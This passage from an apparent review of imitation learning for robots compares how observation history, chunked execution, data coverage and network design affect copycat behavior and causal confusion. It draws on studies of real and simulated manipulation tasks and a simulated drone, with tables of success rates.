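The finding on coverage fits Spencer and colleagues' account. In these tasks the history contains what the policy needs, so by their consistency argument enough varied data should fix the failure. Mark and colleagues tested this on a real robot that replaces the mug in a coffee machine with another. With 200 demonstrations, plain history succeeded in 5% of trials and BPP in 60%. As they added demonstrations, up to the 900 they had collected, plain history first got worse and then caught up with BPP. They attribute the early decline to the greater variety of behavior in the larger dataset. Missing information can't have been the main obstacle, since plain history caught up using more demonstrations with the same inputs.

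But a gap in coverage does harm only if the network has learned something that fails in the gap. A network that counted the button presses could handle a hesitation it had never seen, but one that estimated the count from, say, the usual rhythm of the demonstrations could not. Training on recordings in which rhythm and count disagree would stop the second network from relying on rhythm. For a learner with finite data and all the relevant information, spurious correlation and poor coverage are therefore largely the same problem, because the network keeps relying on a spurious correlation when the data lacks the cases that would correct it.

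BPP can be described both ways. It makes deployment inputs overlap more with training inputs, and it discards nuisance variables, much as de Haan and colleagues' masks do. With BPP, a person chooses what to keep by writing the question that defines a keyframe.

The two descriptions still suggest different repairs, collecting more histories or removing inputs, and both worked on the mug task. The extra training loss shows a limit of each description. The number of buttons pressed is a true cause of the expert's next action, but specifying it in the loss didn't ensure that the network would infer it from reliable evidence. A causal graph over task variables doesn't specify how to infer those variables from pixels. Reweighting is also limited here, because it can't add fumbled grasps to recordings that contain none.

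Mark and colleagues' results don't fully support their further claim that the bottleneck is coverage rather than architecture or training objective. The length of the predicted chunk, which is part of the objective, mattered a great deal. Freezing an image encoder trained on current observations lowered the seven-digit score from 55.5% to 43.5%.

### The same comparison on real robots

Mark and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real two-armed robot. Besides swapping mugs, the robot had to move exactly two handfuls of marshmallows and press a button, search six drawers for keys, and sort three stacked puzzle pieces and restack them in their original order. The table gives the success rate for each task except the puzzle, for which it gives the average share completed. Past-token prediction is Torne and colleagues' method.

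| Policy | Mugs | Puzzle | Marshmallows | Drawers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0% | 6.5% | 40% | 11.1% |
| Plain history | 5% | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| Past-token prediction | 40% | 52% | 35% | 0% |
| BPP | 60% | 56% | 65% | 33.3% |

History lowered success in two tasks and raised it in the other two. The drop was two successes out of 18 trials in the drawer search and, assuming 20 trials, three successes in the marshmallow task. Both differences are too small to establish that history did harm.

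With history, the marshmallow policy sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for another grasp after a successful one. It was replaying the order of the demonstrations regardless of the current image, which resembles the copycat problem. Removing history replaced these errors with different ones: the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly or pressed the button after one handful.

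The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that history did worse on the real robot than in simulation because real recordings contain more incidental variation, such as changing backgrounds and sensor noise. They also report success rates without each policy's held-out action error, so the table can't show whether history improved prediction while harming control.

### Too much of the past or too little

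Many remedies for the copycat problem hide past actions from the policy. For example, a 2023 method by Seo, Hwang, Yang and Kim, which Mark and colleagues mention, limits how much information about past actions leaks into the policy's features. Mark and colleagues argue that such regularization doesn't address coverage, but the only earlier regularizer they tested was past-token prediction, which instead encourages the policy to retain its past actions.

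Torne and colleagues arrived at that method by measuring copying much as Wen, Lin and colleagues had, with a small network that predicts each action from the one before. They computed

predictability ratio = error on the expert's actions / error on the policy's actions.

A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions follow from its previous ones more closely than the expert's do. On three simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained by ordinary regression had ratios above 1, as the copycat account predicts. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

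Across six simulated tasks, Torne and colleagues also report that adding history clearly lowered the performance of diffusion policies, but not of regression policies. The regression policies depended more on their previous actions, so this result counts against blaming copying whenever history hurts performance.

The ratio is an imperfect measure, though. Regression tends to average over the possible actions, which makes movements smooth and easy to predict. A diffusion policy samples an action instead, and if it keeps switching between two good ways to do the task, its actions look unrelated to the past. A low ratio may therefore result from this switching as much as from ignoring history.

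Past-token prediction trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones. During use, the policy can also generate several candidate sequences and carry out the one whose reconstruction of the past best matches what the robot did. On average, policies trained this way did more than 60% better than diffusion policies with plain history and more than 30% better than those without history.

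A robot's own past action can be a good reason for its next one. If demonstrators sometimes went around an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that has started to the left should usually continue, whatever made it start that way. Tying a policy to its own past actions seems to risk the latching that Swamy and colleagues observed in their lever problem, but there the learner's own pull was no evidence about the correct lever.

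On Mark and colleagues' real robot, past-token prediction helped with the mug and puzzle tasks but did little for the marshmallow and drawer tasks. They explain that the arm's past positions show which mug it has moved, but an arm pulling away from the marshmallows follows the same path whether the gripper is full or empty. This explanation is plausible, though they offered it after seeing the results.

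### What more data and a better network change

In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) doubt that plain history is as fragile as earlier work implied. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the history length, the amount of data and the network.

Two of their simulated tasks separate memory from skill. In each, a robot moves a block from its starting place to the center, withdraws, and then moves the block back. The robot grasps the block in one task and pushes it in the other, which is harder because a pushed block easily slides off course. The researchers counted how often the robot returned the block to any of the possible starting places, and how often that place was the right one.

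With half the usual number of demonstrations, policies with long histories did reasonably well at grasping but badly at pushing. When they returned the block, they usually chose the correct place, so they mostly failed at moving the block rather than at remembering where it belonged. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit the limited data, which then worsens covariate shift. With the usual amount of data or more, long histories helped on both tasks.

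The network's design also mattered. A transformer that Torne and colleagues had also used largely failed, sometimes completely, while a network whose action-producing part can attend selectively to individual past frames succeeded on the same data. Agarwal and colleagues also got a high success rate with plain history on a version of the marshmallow task, using 100 demonstrations and a window of 92 steps, although their robot and surroundings differed from those of Mark and colleagues.

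When Agarwal and colleagues reproduced past-token prediction, they found that freezing the image encoder contributed to the method's success, whereas Mark and colleagues had found that freezing it did harm. A drop in performance after adding history can therefore come from a choice of network or training procedure that has little to do with causal confusion. Agarwal and colleagues say that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion explains failures of Diffusion Policy.

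### What a short window hides

If designers leave history out, the policy loses whatever the expert remembered. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, traced a common practice in robotics to this loss. Most policies carry out several actions from each predicted chunk before they look at a new observation. This open-loop execution makes the robot slower to react but usually raises success. The standard explanation is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound.

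Zeng and colleagues compared this with another explanation. An expert is Markovian if its action depends only on the current state of the environment. People aren't Markovian, because they pause, follow plans and remember what they have just tried. Two frames from the middle of a pause don't show how long it has lasted, so a policy that sees only those frames may never move on. Carrying out a long chunk of actions gets the policy past these ambiguous frames.

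In four simulated tasks, policies cloned from people did best with an intermediate number of actions per chunk, while policies cloned from Markovian programs did best with a new observation after every action. For one of the tasks, attaching a leg to a table, the researchers then made the program behave more like a person, for example by waiting for a hidden number of steps. Policies cloned from the modified program did better when they executed more actions between observations.

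They also tested the compounding-error explanation by letting the policies fail at the table task, having the expert take over shortly before each failure, and training on the corrections for three rounds of 40 demonstrations each. If compounding errors were the main reason for long execution, these corrections should have reduced the need for it. The best execution length didn't noticeably change for the policy cloned from the program with human-like habits, and it moved only slightly for the policy cloned from the Markovian program. The corrections fixed missed insertions but not the endless realigning. With only 100 demonstrations, however, even the policy cloned from the Markovian program did better with longer execution, so compounding errors matter when data are scarce.

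This result qualifies the traffic-light model's prediction about expert labels. In that model, labels on the learner's own states helped under all three explanations because the expert reacted only to the light. When the expert also reacts to a private plan, the labels remain ambiguous to a policy with a short window. Hidden information is the dominant influence here, as the third position holds, and the designers created this information gap when they shortened the input.

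Lazzati and colleagues independently support part of this conclusion. According to Zeng and colleagues, they too attribute chunking's success partly to better imitation of non-Markovian experts and partly to fewer compounding errors. They matched chunking's performance on simulated and real robots without using chunks.

Restoring the history had the effect Zeng and colleagues predicted. They tested this on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, with 20 trials for each combination.

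| Frames seen | Pill, 2 actions at a time | Pill, 8 actions | Paper, 2 actions at a time | Paper, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 65% |

With two frames of history, the robot did better when it executed eight actions before observing again, but with eight frames it did better when it executed only two. The eight-frame window gave the best result in each task, but it beat the best short-window policy by only three successes in 20 for the pill and one for the paper. Going from eight frames to twelve lowered the best result in both tasks. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to the extra data that longer histories require, once the added frames stop providing useful information.

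### A drone that repeats its last command

Simulated flight provides the clearest case of copying in these fields. In *Aero-VPA*, a drone learned to cross forests from about 5.5 million frames of an expert program's flights. The expert had information the drone lacked. The drone's velocity commands had a median error of about 0.02 meters per second on held-out frames, but it failed all 60 test missions.

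Swapping inputs between frames showed that the policy relied mainly on the last velocity command sent to the drone. Replacing that command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second and brought it close to the correct output for the other frame. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the output by 0.01. In the expert's recordings, the last command was within about 0.02 of the next one, so the trained policy was about as accurate as a program that repeats the last command.

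This test is more specific than freezing the frames in the driving experiments, because it changes one named input. The mixed inputs are somewhat unnatural, since the command no longer matches the drone's motion. Still, a policy whose output hardly depends on the image or the goal can't steer around trees.

The drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then approached the commanded speed gradually, so its measured velocity reflected earlier commands. The policy could therefore copy from the velocity once the researcher withheld the last command. Removing the velocity too would be risky, because a controller needs to know how fast the drone is moving. De Haan and colleagues' remedy depends on the engineer being able to exclude misleading inputs and keep useful ones, but the velocity measurement was both misleading and useful.

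DAgger, the remedy for covariate shift, also achieved less than its theory might suggest. After one round of DAgger, the drone completed 21.1% of 180 missions. A second round lowered this to 12.8%, and four other training recipes, including removing inputs and giving keyframes extra weight, reached at most 15.6%. The policy's error on the states it reached stayed near 0.5 meters per second, and the DAgger policies still copied the previous command on expert frames.

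Part of the remaining problem may be missing information. The camera's horizontal field of view was only 73 degrees. Between 26% and 36% of the policies' commands pointed outside this view or where there was no valid depth reading, compared with 3.7% for the expert on its own flights. Expert labels can't teach a policy to avoid a tree that its inputs don't show. A separate safety program that stored the last 15 seconds of depth readings and could override the policy raised success from 21.1% to 52.2% without retraining. Crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2% of missions, while timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%.

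All of these experiments were run in simulation, with one training run per recipe. They show that a modern policy can copy almost completely, but results from one drone are little evidence of how many other policies do.

### Shortcuts that feedback does not explain

Some misleading inputs have nothing to do with the policy's past. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands beside it. The recordings fit two policies equally well, one that reaches for the cup and one that reaches for the place next to the bowl. Dai and colleagues report that existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee when the bowl was gone.

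Spencer and colleagues' feedback account doesn't cover this failure, because the policy's past actions didn't remove the bowl. The failure does fall under their broader requirement of full support, since the recordings never showed the cup alone. De Haan and colleagues' account of the inputs fits better, because the bowl is clearly a nuisance variable. More demonstrations of the same arrangement would not help. Dai and colleagues have the human teacher place markers on the relevant objects and describe them in words during training, which supplies the missing causal information.

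The same thing can happen across whole datasets. Generalist policies learn many tasks from collections of recordings made by different laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) finds that these policies learn shortcuts when each part of the collection has little variety and the parts differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory always films drawers from the left and another always films cups from the right. The camera angle then predicts the task, and a policy may reach for a drawer whenever the camera is on the left, even if the instruction mentions a cup. Adding a third laboratory with its own fixed angle would enlarge the dataset without removing the shortcut.

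Giving a policy more history can make a change in its environment more damaging. Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, trained a simulated arm to lift bars that look alike but balance at different points. Policies with 2 and with 16 steps of history both succeeded in 85.6% of trials on bars like those in the demonstrations. On bars with new balance points, the success rate was 21.7% with 2 steps (about 26 of 120 trials) and 6.7% with 16 (about 8 of 120). The longer history should have held more evidence of how a bar tilts, but the 75 demonstrations covered only three balance points, so the network may have learned to associate particular histories with the three demonstrated grasps. The new bars started the covariate shift, although the policy's own movements then added to it.

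### How often it happens when designers avoid it

These studies include eight direct comparisons between a short and a longer history on manipulation tasks: Mark and colleagues' four real tasks, Kajitsuka and colleagues' two sets of bars, and Zeng and colleagues' two real tasks, using the best execution length for each window. The longer history did better in four, worse in three and equally well in one. These counts don't estimate how often a longer history helps, because the researchers didn't choose the tasks at random. They chose most of them because memory matters in them, which favors the longer history, and several wanted to show that plain history needs improvement, which favors finding failures.

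Deployed robots are no better a guide, because most leading policies take only one or two frames as input. Zeng and colleagues say that designers keep this history short because of causal confusion. If so, the failure is rare in practice partly because designers remove the inputs that cause it. Similarly, cars whose policies cannot see the dashboard would never brake in response to its brake light, even if the same policies would readily have learned to do so with the dashboard visible.

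That account of designers' motives is a remark that has not been measured, and there are other reasons to leave history out. In the drawer search, plain history raised training time from about 10 hours to 22. A short window also guards only against past cues. A single frame can still contain the bowl or the camera angle, and a single set of sensor readings can contain the drone's velocity.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding history to three simulated tasks that don't need it: lifting a cube, fitting a square nut over a peg and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Longer histories didn't lower success at lifting the cube with any amount of data. They did lower success on the other two tasks when training used half the usual number of demonstrations. Most of that loss disappeared with twice the usual number, and the loss on the nut task was no longer statistically significant.
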